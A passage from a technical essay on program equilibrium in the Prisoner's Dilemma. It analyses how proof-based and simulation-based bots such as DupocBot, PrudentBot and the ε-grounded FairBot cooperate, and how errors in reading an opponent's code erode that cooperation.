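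The second proof needs stronger axioms. To prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that DupocBot will not find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but only for the second proof, because it could not cooperate with its own copy if it used the same axioms for both. Critch and colleagues left open whether a version of PrudentBot with limited proof lengths exists.

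Oesterheld adapts PrudentBot to opponents that randomise. The adapted version requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. An ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, so it passes this test exactly when θ is at most 1 − ε.

### Four designs that cooperate with one another

Oesterheld's 2022 theorem shows that the ε-grounded FairBot and three proof-based programs, DupocBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot, all cooperate with one another if 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε. This wasn't guaranteed in advance, because the ε-grounded FairBot comes from a different line of work than the proof-based programs.

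The table gives each row program's action against each column program, with C for cooperate and D for defect. The CooperateBot column follows from the definitions and is not part of the theorem.

| | DupocBot | CIMCIC | PrudentBot | ε-grounded FairBot | CliqueBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | C | C | C | C | D | C |
| CIMCIC | C | C | C | C | D | C |
| PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | D | D |
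| ε-grounded FairBot | C | C | C | C | C with probability ε, otherwise D | C |
| CliqueBot | D | D | D | D | C | D |

DupocBot and the ε-grounded FairBot show how a program that searches for proofs and a program that simulates its opponent can cooperate with each other. Let A be the statement that FairBot is certain to cooperate with DupocBot, and B the statement that DupocBot cooperates with FairBot.

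DupocBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic can prove that FairBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, so does FairBot, because FairBot either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's action. Therefore, if FairBot's cooperation is provable, FairBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that FairBot cooperates. DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates, and FairBot cooperates too.

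Peano arithmetic deals with fixed statements, but FairBot uses random numbers, so the proof needs a way to handle chance. Oesterheld treats the random numbers as a string of bits that FairBot receives as an extra input. If ε is 1/8, for example, FairBot cooperates outright when the first three bits are all 0. The proof then shows that FairBot cooperates both when the string begins with three zeros and when it doesn't.

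FairBot needs at most one simulation here, because DupocBot never starts another. The argument works because FairBot's action follows DupocBot's so closely that DupocBot is in almost the same position as when it faces a copy of itself.

Every pair of programs from the set is also an equilibrium. The three proof-based programs cooperate only with opponents that cooperate with them, so no program can earn more than 3 against any of them. The bound ε ≤ 2/3 ensures that no program can earn more than 3 against FairBot either. Programs in the set earn 3 against each other, so no player can gain by switching.

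CliqueBot defects against every program whose text differs from its own. The proof-based programs find no proof that it will cooperate, so they defect too. FairBot still cooperates with probability ε, so the expected payoffs are 1 + 3ε for CliqueBot and 1 − ε for FairBot, the same as when FairBot plays DefectBot.

This difference comes from how the programs treat behaviourally equivalent opponents. Barasz and colleagues call two programs behaviourally equivalent if Peano arithmetic can prove that they choose the same action against every opponent. DupocBot and PrudentBot always treat equivalent opponents alike, but CliqueBot cooperates with itself and defects against an equivalent program whose text is different.

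### Where this robustness stops

The theorem concerns four designs from one small literature, all built to reward cooperation. Barasz and colleagues show that the set can't be extended to include every program of that kind. They describe WaitFairBots, a series of DupocBot variants that are slower to reach a conclusion about their opponents. They report that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with the slower WaitFairBots. A modal agent is a program that chooses its action only by what it can prove about how its opponent treats it and certain simpler programs. There is also no best modal agent, because if two of them ever act differently, some third one cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

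DupocBot, CIMCIC and the ε-grounded FairBot all earn 3 against CooperateBot when they could earn 4. Whether this is a mistake depends on where the CooperateBot came from. Barasz and colleagues argue that many things act like CooperateBots without being agents. Their example is a cold virus that in effect cooperates with its host by not making them seriously ill. The host has no reason to cooperate in return by infecting other people.

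In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld accepts this for inanimate objects but is more cautious about programs written by a strategic opponent. The opponent might have picked CooperateBot at random from a hierarchy of programs. The second program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. Defecting against one member of the hierarchy gains 1 if that member is the opponent, but loses 3 if the next member is. So defecting doesn't increase the expected payoff if each member is at least a third as likely as the one before it. If each is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before, the condition is 1 − ε ≥ 1/3, or ε ≤ 2/3, the same bound as for FairBot. The hierarchy works like FairBot's chain of simulations, except that the player randomizes when choosing a program, instead of the program randomizing when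 it runs.

Exploiting CooperateBot also makes a program more complicated. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it can't both provably cooperate with DupocBot and defect against CooperateBot. To do both, an agent has to examine how the opponent treats some third program, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot. Filan notes that complexity is a disadvantage among proof-based programs, because it makes a program harder for others to prove things about.

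That drawback is greatest for neural networks. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large one. DupocBot would then defect, even if the network were certain to cooperate. Critch and colleagues count it as an advantage that DupocBot rewards only cooperation it can verify, because this gives designers a reason to make their programs legible. They also argue that systems that don't use formal logic could behave similarly if they can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about how they do so. One of their example programs looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or at least 90 per cent of the time if q is 0.95. But this program still relies on a proof, and no theorem yet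 shows that two neural networks that merely predict each other well would cooperate in the same way.

The ε-grounded FairBot avoids the difficulty because it can run a network without understanding it, but it needs a copy it can run and enough time.

All of these theorems also assume that each program receives exactly the code that the other player submitted. Barasz and colleagues list the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" among the most artificial features of their model, and Oesterheld expects that in practice players will usually not see each other's full code. The assumption matters because the 2/3 bound requires the program that FairBot simulates to cooperate as often as its actual opponent does. Similarly, DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation requires its proof to be about its actual opponent. If either program receives different code, its simulation or proof can be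 correct but describe a program other than its opponent.

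## What happens to an ε-grounded program that misreads its opponent?

Two ε-grounded FairBots always cooperate when they read each other correctly. If each reading has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, they may cooperate 99 per cent of the time, or only 50 per cent. The rate depends on whether the simulated programs can misread too and, if so, on how long the chain of simulations is.

Suppose that a program misreads a cooperating opponent as a defecting one with probability δ (the false alarm rate) and never makes the opposite mistake (so the miss rate is 0). Suppose also that δ is the same for every program and that errors in separate readings are independent. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions and the payoff formula 1 + 3y − x, not taken from experiments.

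FairBot misreads its opponent when a change to the opponent's code affects what the code does, for example when "Cooperate" becomes "Defect". A change that stops the code from running has the same effect if FairBot treats a failed simulation as a defection. Added spaces and comments don't mislead FairBot.

### Errors in the real match only

Under error in play only, the simulated opponent reads correctly, so it is certain to cooperate. The real FairBot defects only if it runs the simulation, which has probability 1 − ε, and also misreads, which has probability δ. It therefore cooperates with probability

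1 − (1 − ε)δ.

If ε and δ are both 0.01, this is 0.9901, and each player earns 2.98 instead of 3. The length of the chain makes no difference, because only the outermost reading can go wrong.

The pair is also very nearly an equilibrium. A player who switches to CooperateBot earns 2.97, and one who switches to DefectBot earns 1.03. The best deviation exploits the errors by cooperating when it reads FairBot's exact text and defecting when it reads anything else. Simulated programs receive FairBot's exact text, so a program that receives an altered text can infer that it is in the real match, where FairBot's simulation doesn't reveal its action. If the channel alters the text only when it causes a misreading, this deviation gains εδ, or 0.0001, because FairBot also defects in almost all of those cases.

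The gain is much larger if the channel often makes harmless changes. Suppose every submitted program arrives with an extra comment at the top, while simulated programs receive a clean copy. FairBot ignores the comment, but its opponent can use it to recognise every real match. An opponent that cooperates in the simulation and defects in the match earns 1 + 3 × 0.9901 = 3.97. Without errors, FairBot's equilibrium required the opponent to act the same way in the simulation and the match.

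FairBot could remove this clue by passing its own code through a copy of the channel before giving it to the simulated opponent. But then the simulated opponent can misread too, so errors can occur at every reading instead of only in play.

### Errors at every reading

Let x be the probability that a FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself when every reading can go wrong. The program cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent, which is in the same position and cooperates with probability x, and it reads that cooperation correctly with probability 1 − δ. So

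x = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − δ)x, which gives x = ε / [ε + (1 − ε)δ].

If ε and δ are both 0.01, x is about 0.50 and each player earns 2.01. If ε is 0.1 and δ is still 0.01, x is about 0.92.

We can see why by following the chain inwards from the real program. Each run either cooperates outright, with probability ε, or starts a simulation. If it starts a simulation, it either misreads the result, which happens with overall probability (1 − ε)δ, or passes on the correct answer. The first outright cooperation or misreading we reach decides what the real program does. If it is a misreading, the answer becomes "defect", and every run outside it passes that answer on unchanged.

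The odds of cooperation are therefore ε to (1 − ε)δ, so they depend mainly on the ratio of δ to ε. When the two are small and equal, cooperation and defection are about equally likely. Making the readings ten times more accurate doesn't help if ε also becomes ten times smaller, because the chains become ten times longer.

The average number of simulations in a chain is S = (1 − ε)/ε, so the formula can also be written as x = 1/(1 + δS). With ε = δ = 0.01, x is higher than the 37 per cent for a fixed chain of 100 readings, because chain lengths vary and the short ones often contain no errors.

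The table shows how often two copies cooperate for other values:

| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| δ = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| δ = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

A small ε limits what DefectBot can gain, but errors give a player a reason to choose a large one. When δ is 0.01, two FairBots need an ε of about 0.5 to cooperate 99 per cent of the time, and DefectBot then earns 2.5 against either of them.

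CliqueBot reads its opponent only once, so with a 1 per cent false alarm rate it cooperates with a copy 99 per cent of the time. A FairBot with ε = 0.01 would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 to match that. On the same channel, FairBot's false alarm rate will be lower than CliqueBot's because FairBot ignores harmless changes. Whether the rate is a hundred times lower depends on how many of the channel's changes are harmless.

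The fall to 50 per cent also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that, with probability δ, every reading in a match goes wrong, and otherwise none does. In a faulty match, each FairBot cooperates only when it does so outright, with probability ε, and in any other match it always cooperates. The average cooperation rate is 1 − (1 − ε)δ, or 0.99 again.

A reader that misreads a text the same way every time therefore does much less damage than one that judges it afresh each time. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs in such games could be prompts interpreted by language models. If a model's judgement of the same prompt varied from run to run, it would make the more damaging kind of error.

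### Cooperating more becomes the better choice

When every reading can go wrong independently, two FairBots with ε = δ = 0.01 are not in equilibrium. Consider a player whose program cooperates with FairBot with probability x. Allowing for misreading, FairBot cooperates with probability y = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − δ)x. The player's payoff is

1 + 3ε + [3(1 − ε)(1 − δ) − 1]x.

With these numbers the bracket is 1.94, so the payoff rises steeply with x. A second FairBot has an x of only 0.50, because it keeps misreading its opponent, and it earns 2.01. CooperateBot doesn't read its opponent, so its x is 1 and it earns 2.97. DefectBot earns only 1.03, so FairBot still deters defection, but it defects more often than is good for the player who submitted it.

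The other player benefits from the switch too. Against CooperateBot, FairBot's chain has at most one simulation, so FairBot cooperates 99 per cent of the time and its player earns 3.01. But the new pair isn't an equilibrium either, since FairBot's player could now submit DefectBot and earn 4.

CooperateBot is the extreme case of an ε-grounded FairBot, with ε equal to 1. Smaller increases in ε also help. If one player raises ε from 0.01 to 0.5 and the other keeps 0.01, the first player's program cooperates 98 per cent of the time and the second's 97 per cent, and the first player earns 2.93. One player can therefore shorten the chains for both programs without any agreement.

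Two FairBots are in exact equilibrium only if the bracket is 0, which requires (1 − ε)(1 − δ) = 1/3. Even a small δ therefore leaves only one value of ε that works. If δ is 0.01, both players must set ε to about 0.663. If ε is lower, a player gains by cooperating more often than FairBot does, and if it is higher, by cooperating less often. Without errors, any positive ε up to 2/3 works, because two FairBots cooperate every time and no program can cooperate more than that.

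### Forgiving a simulated defection

One possible repair is to forgive some of the defections that appear in the simulation, since many of them come from errors:

```
1  with probability ε:
2      return Cooperate
3  action = opponent(this program)
4  if action is Defect, then with probability g:
5      return Cooperate
6  return action
```

This program would act the same way if it made the random choice in line 4 before running the simulation. It cooperates with fixed probability u = ε + (1 − ε)g, whatever the simulation's result, and otherwise copies that result. So it cooperates exactly as often as an ordinary FairBot whose ε is u. The only difference is that it runs some simulations whose results it doesn't use.

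The earlier formulas therefore apply with u in place of ε. For ε = δ = 0.01 and errors at every reading, they give:

| g | How often two copies cooperate | Payoff of each copy | CooperateBot's payoff against it | DefectBot's payoff against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.01 | 2.97 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.96 | 2.98 | 1.92 |
| 0.66 | 0.995 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

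A little forgiveness restores most of the cooperation. At g = 0.66 the copies cooperate 99.5 per cent of the time, and no other program earns more against them. But DefectBot now earns as much as the forgiving program does, so a player would lose nothing by switching to it, and the switch would leave the opponent with 0.34.

There is also no margin for error in the estimate of δ. If 2 per cent of readings are wrong instead of 1 per cent, two copies with g = 0.66 earn 2.98 each, less than the 2.99 that DefectBot still earns against them.

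A value such as 0.3 looks like the better choice in practice. The best deviation then gains only about 0.02, by cooperating more, while switching to DefectBot loses more than 1. The pair is not formally an equilibrium, but many players would ignore so small a gain. It would become a problem if many players switched to CooperateBot, because the others would then have a reason to submit DefectBot.

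Misreading defection as cooperation acts as unintended forgiveness. If each reading also makes this error 1 per cent of the time, two ordinary FairBots with ε = 0.01 cooperate 67 per cent of the time instead of 50, and DefectBot's payoff rises from 1.03 to 1.06.

Where possible, reading more carefully is a better repair, because it doesn't reward defectors. Suppose each program receives three independently transmitted copies of its opponent's code and uses the version on which at least two agree. The chance of a misreading falls from 0.01 to about 0.0003. Two FairBots with ε = 0.01 then cooperate 97 per cent of the time, and DefectBot still earns only 1.03. The program should compare the texts and run only one of them, because running all three could make the simulations multiply without end. Comparing copies doesn't help against a disguised program, because every copy is misleading.

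### Tit for tat under noise

Tit for tat has a similar weakness. It won both of political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, held around 1980, against 14 entries in the first and 63 in the second. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, reran the second tournament 25,000 times with the original code, and tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. When they gave each move a 1 per cent chance of being flipped, it fell to about 28th place. They add that this comparison is a little unfair, since many entrants would have planned for noise if the rules had included it. When two tit for tat players meet, a single slip makes them take turns retaliating until another slip occurs. If slips are equally likely in both directions, each player ends up cooperating half the time,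 however rare the slips are. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a generous tit for tat did very well against players who had not adapted to noise. A "contrite" version, which accepts retaliation for its own slips, did even better against players who had adapted. Contrition is hard to build into a program that misreads its opponent, because the program doesn't detect its own mistake.

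People playing with noise also become more forgiving. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 subjects play repeated games in which some chosen moves were reversed. In the games where cooperation was most valuable, subjects kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 42 per cent of the time without errors, 77 per cent with an error rate of 1 in 16, and 66 per cent with 1 in 8. These errors changed the moves themselves, not how players perceived them, but the incentives were much like FairBot's. Whenever cooperation gave the partner at least twice what it cost, a player facing tit for tat did better by always cooperating. Many subjects waited for two or three defections in a row before punishing, which FairBot can't do because it sees only one simulated action. However, an opponent who defects every other round never triggers this punishment, and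 would earn about 3.5 per round in the game used here.

### When a correct reading predicts the wrong action

A simulation can predict the wrong move even when the program has read its opponent's code correctly. Suppose the opponent defects with probability 0.1, using its own private random numbers. FairBot simulates the right code, but the simulated and real runs draw different numbers. When the opponent defects, FairBot's simulation still shows cooperation nine times out of ten, so FairBot usually cooperates.

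This doesn't weaken deterrence in the game used here. With ε = 0.01, FairBot defects 9.9 per cent of the time, mostly in matches where the opponent has cooperated. The opponent gains 0.1 on average from its own defections and loses 3 × 0.099, or about 0.3, from FairBot's. The payoff formula has no xy term, so it doesn't matter which matches FairBot defects in.

The same reasoning suggests how much to punish an opponent that defects 5 per cent more often, a question Oesterheld raises in the interview with Filan. FairBot defects just under 5 per cent more often in return, which lowers the opponent's payoff by about three times what it gained from the extra defections.

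Private randomness differs from misreading because the simulated action has the right probabilities. FairBot cooperates in some matches where its opponent defects and defects in some where its opponent cooperates, and these errors balance out apart from the small effect of ε. The misreading considered above only turns cooperation into defection, so its effects add up along the chain. Private randomness also doesn't affect a pair of FairBots that read each other correctly, because each is certain to cooperate.

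### Three pirates and two lawyers

In some other games, punishment works only if it comes at the right moment. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can instead defect by running off with 14, leaving the cooperators with nothing. If more than one defects, the first two in numerical order get 14 each and the third gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer achieves nothing and costs a piece of gold if nobody defects. Two lawyers enforce a division of 9 each, whatever the third pirate does.

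Any two pirates can limit the third's payoff to 9 by both hiring lawyers, so Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and gets 10. Programs that simulate one another can reach it if they share a list of random numbers. They then simulate the same imaginary repeated game, so they detect the same defections and hire their lawyers at the same time. In this version, if a simulated program uses private random numbers, the simulation returns a special symbol instead of an action, and the others can punish the program for that alone.

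Without a shared list, the first pirate can profit by defecting with probability 3/4. Each of the other two sees a defection in its simulations with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate actually does. The two therefore hire lawyers together at most 9/16 of the time, and sometimes they do so when the first pirate has cooperated. The first pirate gets 10.75 on average, or about 10.66 if the other two punish by defecting instead of hiring lawyers.

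Simulating more rounds doesn't reveal more. Each program now passes the rest of its own private list to the programs it simulates. An opponent can base its choice on a number further down the list, which every simulation in that match shares. All the simulated rounds then show the same action, so they count as one observation.

Cooper and colleagues also prove that no other program that works only by simulation can reach full cooperation here without shared randomness. In any match, such a program simulates down to some depth and can observe only what its opponents do at smaller depths. Let d be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches at least 3/4 of the time, and suppose pirate 1 defects whenever it reaches depth d. Pirate 2 can notice this only if it reaches depth d + 1 or more.

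Pirate 1 gains four pieces by defecting when the two lawyers don't appear together, and gets one piece less than under full cooperation when they do. Even if pirate 3 always notices, deterrence requires pirate 2 to reach depth d + 1 at least 3/4 of the time. But pirate 2 could then defect at that depth, so to deter pirate 2, pirate 1 would need to reach depth d + 2 at least 3/4 of the time, which contradicts the choice of d.

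### Why two-player cooperation survives

The pirates' payoffs depend on combinations of actions, because a second lawyer matters only if there is a first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 1 + 3y − x, each player's payoff is the sum of a term that depends only on its own action and a term that depends only on the opponent's. Cooper and colleagues call such games additively separable.

They prove that in these games, simulation-based programs without shared randomness can reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem that gives each player strictly more than its minimax payoff. These outcomes include mutual cooperation and the unequal bargain with payoffs of 3.4 and 1.8.

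For FairBot, the bound on ε is still 2/3. Cooper and colleagues calculate that cooperation is stable if ε is less than 1/6 in a three-player game where a player who defects with probability q gains 5q and loses 6(1 − ε)q.

In other versions of the dilemma, an opponent can gain by sometimes defecting. Suppose a lone defector gets 7 instead of 4, while the other payoffs stay at 3, 1 and 0. An opponent that defects with probability q, and whose defection FairBot detects with probability at most q, earns at least 3 + q − 3q². At q = 1/6 this is about 3.08, compared with 3 from cooperating. A corollary in Cooper and colleagues' paper implies that, without shared randomness, their programs can't sustain full cooperation whenever the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs add up to more than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation. Many definitions of the Prisoner's Dilemma exclude such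 payoffs, because the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating.

Simulating the opponent more than once can help. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the first player can keep 3 dollars or send them to the second player, who receives double and can keep all 6 or return 4. If the first player's program sends the money after one simulated return, the second player can earn an average of 2.25 by keeping everything a quarter of the time, compared with 2 for always returning 4. If the program requires two independent simulations to show a return, the second player earns the most by always returning 4. The extra simulation can't start an endless chain because the second player's program returns the money without simulating anyone. If the first player's program can misread its opponent, however, the stricter test would roughly double the rate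 of false alarms.

Players who lack a public source of random numbers may be able to create one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player include a random string of bits in its program. The programs then combine the strings and use the result to generate a common list of random numbers. If the other players choose their strings at random, no single player can bias the outcome. However, a string of limited length limits the depth of simulation, and a program that could detect that it was at the greatest depth could defect safely, because no other program would be simulating it. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this impractical to exploit, but leave the question for future work.

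Shared random numbers don't solve the problem of misreading. Two FairBots that use a common list still run the same average number of simulations, and each reading is still wrong with probability δ. When any reading can be wrong and ε = δ = 0.01, they again cooperate only half the time.

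## What happens to a proof-based program that misreads its opponent?

DupocBot searches for a proof instead of running its opponent, so it has no chain of simulations in which errors can build up. Two DupocBots can cooperate 99 per cent of the time at an error rate where two ε-grounded FairBots cooperate half the time. But a small change in what DupocBot tries to prove can reduce the 99 per cent to zero.

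### A correct proof about another program

Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, but this makes DupocBot unexploitable only when it reads its opponent correctly. If the channel altered the opponent's code, the proof can be valid but apply to the altered program rather than the one submitted.

Suppose a player submits DefectBot, whose only line is "return Defect", and the channel changes the last word to "Cooperate". DupocBot then reads CooperateBot, proves that it cooperates, and cooperates in return. DupocBot gets 0 and DefectBot gets 4. If this misreading happens with probability m (the miss rate), then by the payoff formula DupocBot averages 1 − m and DefectBot averages 1 + 3m. The average payoffs are the same when DefectBot plays an ε-grounded FairBot that reads correctly and has ε = m.

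A longer search or stronger axioms wouldn't help, because the proof contains no mistake. The player needs a more accurate reading of the code.

If DupocBot receives its opponent's exact code, a defecting program can't fool it by including words that suggest cooperation, because there is no valid proof that a defector cooperates. To exploit DupocBot, the opponent's author has to rely on errors in the channel that transmits the code, for example by writing a defecting program that a common copying error would turn into a cooperative one.

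Random damage is more likely to cause false alarms. Garbled text usually isn't a working program, and DupocBot defects if it can't prove anything about what it reads. It can handle an added comment by proving that the comment has no effect. But if its proof search has a length limit, enough harmless padding can still cause a false alarm. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and here the statement has to specify the opponent's program.

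### Ignoring errors

The calculations below use the same assumptions as those for FairBot, with independent false alarms at rate δ and no misses. The results follow from these assumptions and do not come from a published source.

Suppose DupocBot's proofs assume that programs never misread each other. When it reads its copy correctly, it finds a proof of cooperation by the usual argument from Löb's theorem, and cooperates. When it misreads its copy, which happens with probability δ, it finds no proof and defects. It therefore cooperates with probability 1 − δ, and each player earns 3 − 2δ on average, or 2.98 if δ is 0.01. Errors don't compound, because each program reads its opponent only once and the proof covers the rest of the mutual dependence between their choices.

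But even if the code arrived intact, the proof is now slightly wrong about the match. It shows that the copy cooperates when it receives DupocBot's exact text, whereas in the match the copy receives that text through the channel and cooperates only 99 per cent of the time.

This hardly matters when DupocBot plays a copy of itself, but another opponent can exploit it with the trick that worked against FairBot. That opponent cooperates when it sees DupocBot's exact text and defects when it sees a comment that the channel has added. DupocBot correctly proves that the opponent would cooperate with the exact text, so it cooperates. The opponent sees the comment, defects and earns 3.97 on average.

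### Requiring certainty

The obvious fix is to make DupocBot reason about what its opponent will do with the text that actually arrives. Suppose DupocBot now cooperates only if it can prove that an opponent reading through the channel is certain to cooperate.

This version still cooperates with CooperateBot, which ignores its input, but not with a copy of itself. The copy defects when it misreads its opponent, which happens with probability δ, so a sound proof system can't prove that it is certain to cooperate. Each program therefore defects whether or not it misreads the other, and both players earn 1, the same as two DefectBots.

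Cooperation ends completely whatever the size of δ, even at an error rate of one in a billion, whereas FairBot's cooperation falls gradually as errors become more common. A DupocBot that accounts for errors in this way does much worse against a copy of itself than one that ignores them.

### Accepting a high probability

The repair is to require a high probability of cooperation instead of certainty:

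```
1  if there is a proof that opponent(N(this program)) = Cooperate
       with probability at least θ:
2      return Cooperate
3  return Defect
```

Suppose both players submit this program and θ is at most 1 − δ. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with probability at least θ, and B the same statement about the second.

1. Suppose B is provable. The first program then finds a proof and cooperates whenever it reads the second correctly, which has probability 1 − δ. This is at least θ, so A is true. By the same reasoning, if A is provable, then B is true.
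2. Peano arithmetic can follow step 1, given the two programs' code and a description of the channel. It can therefore prove "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "A and B".
4. Each program finds the proof it needs whenever it reads correctly. Both therefore cooperate with probability 1 − δ and earn 3 − 2δ.

Step 2 requires proving statements about probability in Peano arithmetic. If randomness is a string of bits, as in Oesterheld's 2022 note, we can prove these by counting cases. For example, to prove that an event has probability at least 7/8, it is enough to show that it happens for seven of the eight three-bit strings. The same method works for a channel whose errors depend on random bits.

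If θ is greater than 1 − δ, cooperation collapses. Neither program can cooperate more than 1 − δ of the time, so the statement that each needs to prove is false. Both searches fail and both programs always defect. The table shows what each player earns if the programs have an accurate description of the channel:

| | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.9 | 2.998 | 2.98 | 2.8 |
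| θ = 0.99 | 2.998 | 2.98 | 1 |
| θ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The closest published result concerns a program, described by Critch and colleagues, that cooperates with probability q after proving that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. That program randomises deliberately, whereas here the uncertainty comes from the channel. Critch and colleagues use the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and add that two copies of the program both cooperate with probability at least q² if their random choices are independent. For two misreading programs, the corresponding figure is (1 − δ)², or about 98 per cent if δ is 0.01.

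The trick with the comment also fails against the repaired program. The program checks what the opponent does with the text that arrives, including the comment, so it finds no proof of cooperation and defects.

### Choosing the threshold

A low θ protects against collapse, but it lets an opponent defect some of the time. An opponent that provably cooperates with probability exactly θ passes the test and earns 1 + 3(1 − δ) − θ, which is 1 − δ − θ more than a copy would earn. The other player loses three times that amount. For example, if δ is 0.01 and θ is 0.9, the opponent gets 3.07 instead of 2.98, and the other player gets 2.71 instead of 2.98. If θ is even slightly above 0.99, both players get 1 instead of 2.98. So it is better to set θ a little too low than a little too high.

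To set θ, the designer needs an upper bound on δ. The error rate of a real channel can't be derived in Peano arithmetic, so someone has to estimate it and give the program the estimate as a premise. If the estimate is that at most 2 per cent of readings are wrong, θ can be 0.98.

Overestimating the error rate does little harm, because it only makes θ somewhat lower than necessary. Underestimating it doesn't stop two copies from cooperating, because their proofs use the assumed error rate, not the real one, but those proofs then rest on a false premise. If the designer assumes an error rate of at most 1 per cent and the true rate is 10 per cent, each program proves that the other cooperates at least 99 per cent of the time, when it does so only 90 per cent of the time. The DupocBot that ignores errors is the extreme case, with an assumed error rate of 0.

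Two designers don't have to agree on the estimate, provided each chooses a θ that fits their own. Similarly, Barasz and colleagues point out that two DupocBots can cooperate even if one's axioms include the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other's include the claim that it is not. Here, if the second program's axioms prove that the first cooperates often enough, the first program's axioms can prove that such a proof exists, and therefore that the second cooperates often enough too. The second program's axioms can reproduce this reasoning, so Löb's theorem applies as before.

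A threshold that lets a program cooperate with its copy can still be too high for it to cooperate with other cooperative programs. Suppose the repaired DupocBot faces an ε-grounded FairBot, errors can occur at every reading, and ε and δ are both 0.01. Unless FairBot cooperates outright, it cooperates only if it reads DupocBot correctly and the simulated DupocBot reads FairBot correctly. FairBot can therefore cooperate at most about 98.03 per cent of the time (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99²). DupocBot cooperates with both FairBot and its own copy if θ = 0.98, but only with its copy if θ = 0.99.

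### PrudentBot and deliberate randomness

Proposition 10 of Oesterheld's note describes a similar collapse of cooperation without any misreading. The adapted PrudentBot cooperates only if its opponent provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is higher than 1 − ε, PrudentBot defects against an ε-grounded FairBot, which then cooperates only with probability ε.

If ε is 0.1 and θ is 0.9, PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate and earn 3 each. If θ is 0.95 instead, PrudentBot requires more certainty than FairBot's design allows, so it earns 1.3 and FairBot earns 0.9.

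The proposition's statement should say "θ > 1 − ε" instead of "θ ≥ 1 − ε". As written, it implies that PrudentBot defects when θ = 1 − ε, but PrudentBot cooperates in that case, as in the proof and the note's main theorem. PrudentBot requires FairBot to defect against DefectBot with probability *at least* θ, and FairBot does so with probability exactly 1 − ε.

If programs can also misread defectors as cooperators, PrudentBot has to allow for that too. A DupocBot with miss rate m cooperates with DefectBot with probability m. It therefore defects with probability 1 − m, and passes PrudentBot's second test only if θ is at most 1 − m.

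The second test is also harder to pass when proofs have limited length, because a proof that DupocBot's search fails against DefectBot may be longer than the search limit. Duclaux and colleagues construct a PrudentBot with limited proof lengths, which Critch and colleagues had left as an open problem. But whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with its own copy, when both have the same limit depends on an unsolved question about how long proofs of consistency must be. The repaired DupocBot avoids this difficulty with its copy because it only has to prove that a search succeeds.

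### Uncertainty about which program it faces

All the programs above treat the text they receive as their opponent's code. TauDupocBot, the version of DupocBot that Duclaux and colleagues adapted to partial information in November 2026, instead receives a belief, in the form of a probability for each program that its opponent might be:

```
1  total = 0
2  for each program the opponent might be:
3      if there is a proof that it cooperates when it is certain
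           that it faces TauDupocBot:
4          add its probability to total
5  if total is at least α:
6      return Cooperate
7  return Defect
```

The caution parameter, α, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose TauDupocBot assigns probability 0.6 to facing a copy of itself, 0.25 to CooperateBot and 0.15 to DefectBot, and it can prove that the first two cooperate. Their combined probability is 0.85, so TauDupocBot cooperates if α is 0.8 and defects if α is 0.9.

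Duclaux and colleagues call TauDupocBot exploitable because its actual opponent may not be one of the programs counted in the total. In the example, the opponent might be DefectBot, or a defector to which the belief gives no probability. If α is 0.8, TauDupocBot cooperates anyway and gets 0.

The threshold α allows for doubt about which program the opponent is, while θ allows for doubt about what a known program will do. A program on a noisy channel might need both, because even if it has identified its opponent as probably a copy of itself, that copy may misread it.

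Setting α to 1 has much the same effect as setting θ to 1. When programs can't identify each other perfectly, the belief systems that Duclaux and colleagues test give every program in the library some probability, including DefectBot. The total is therefore always below 1, and TauDupocBot always defects.

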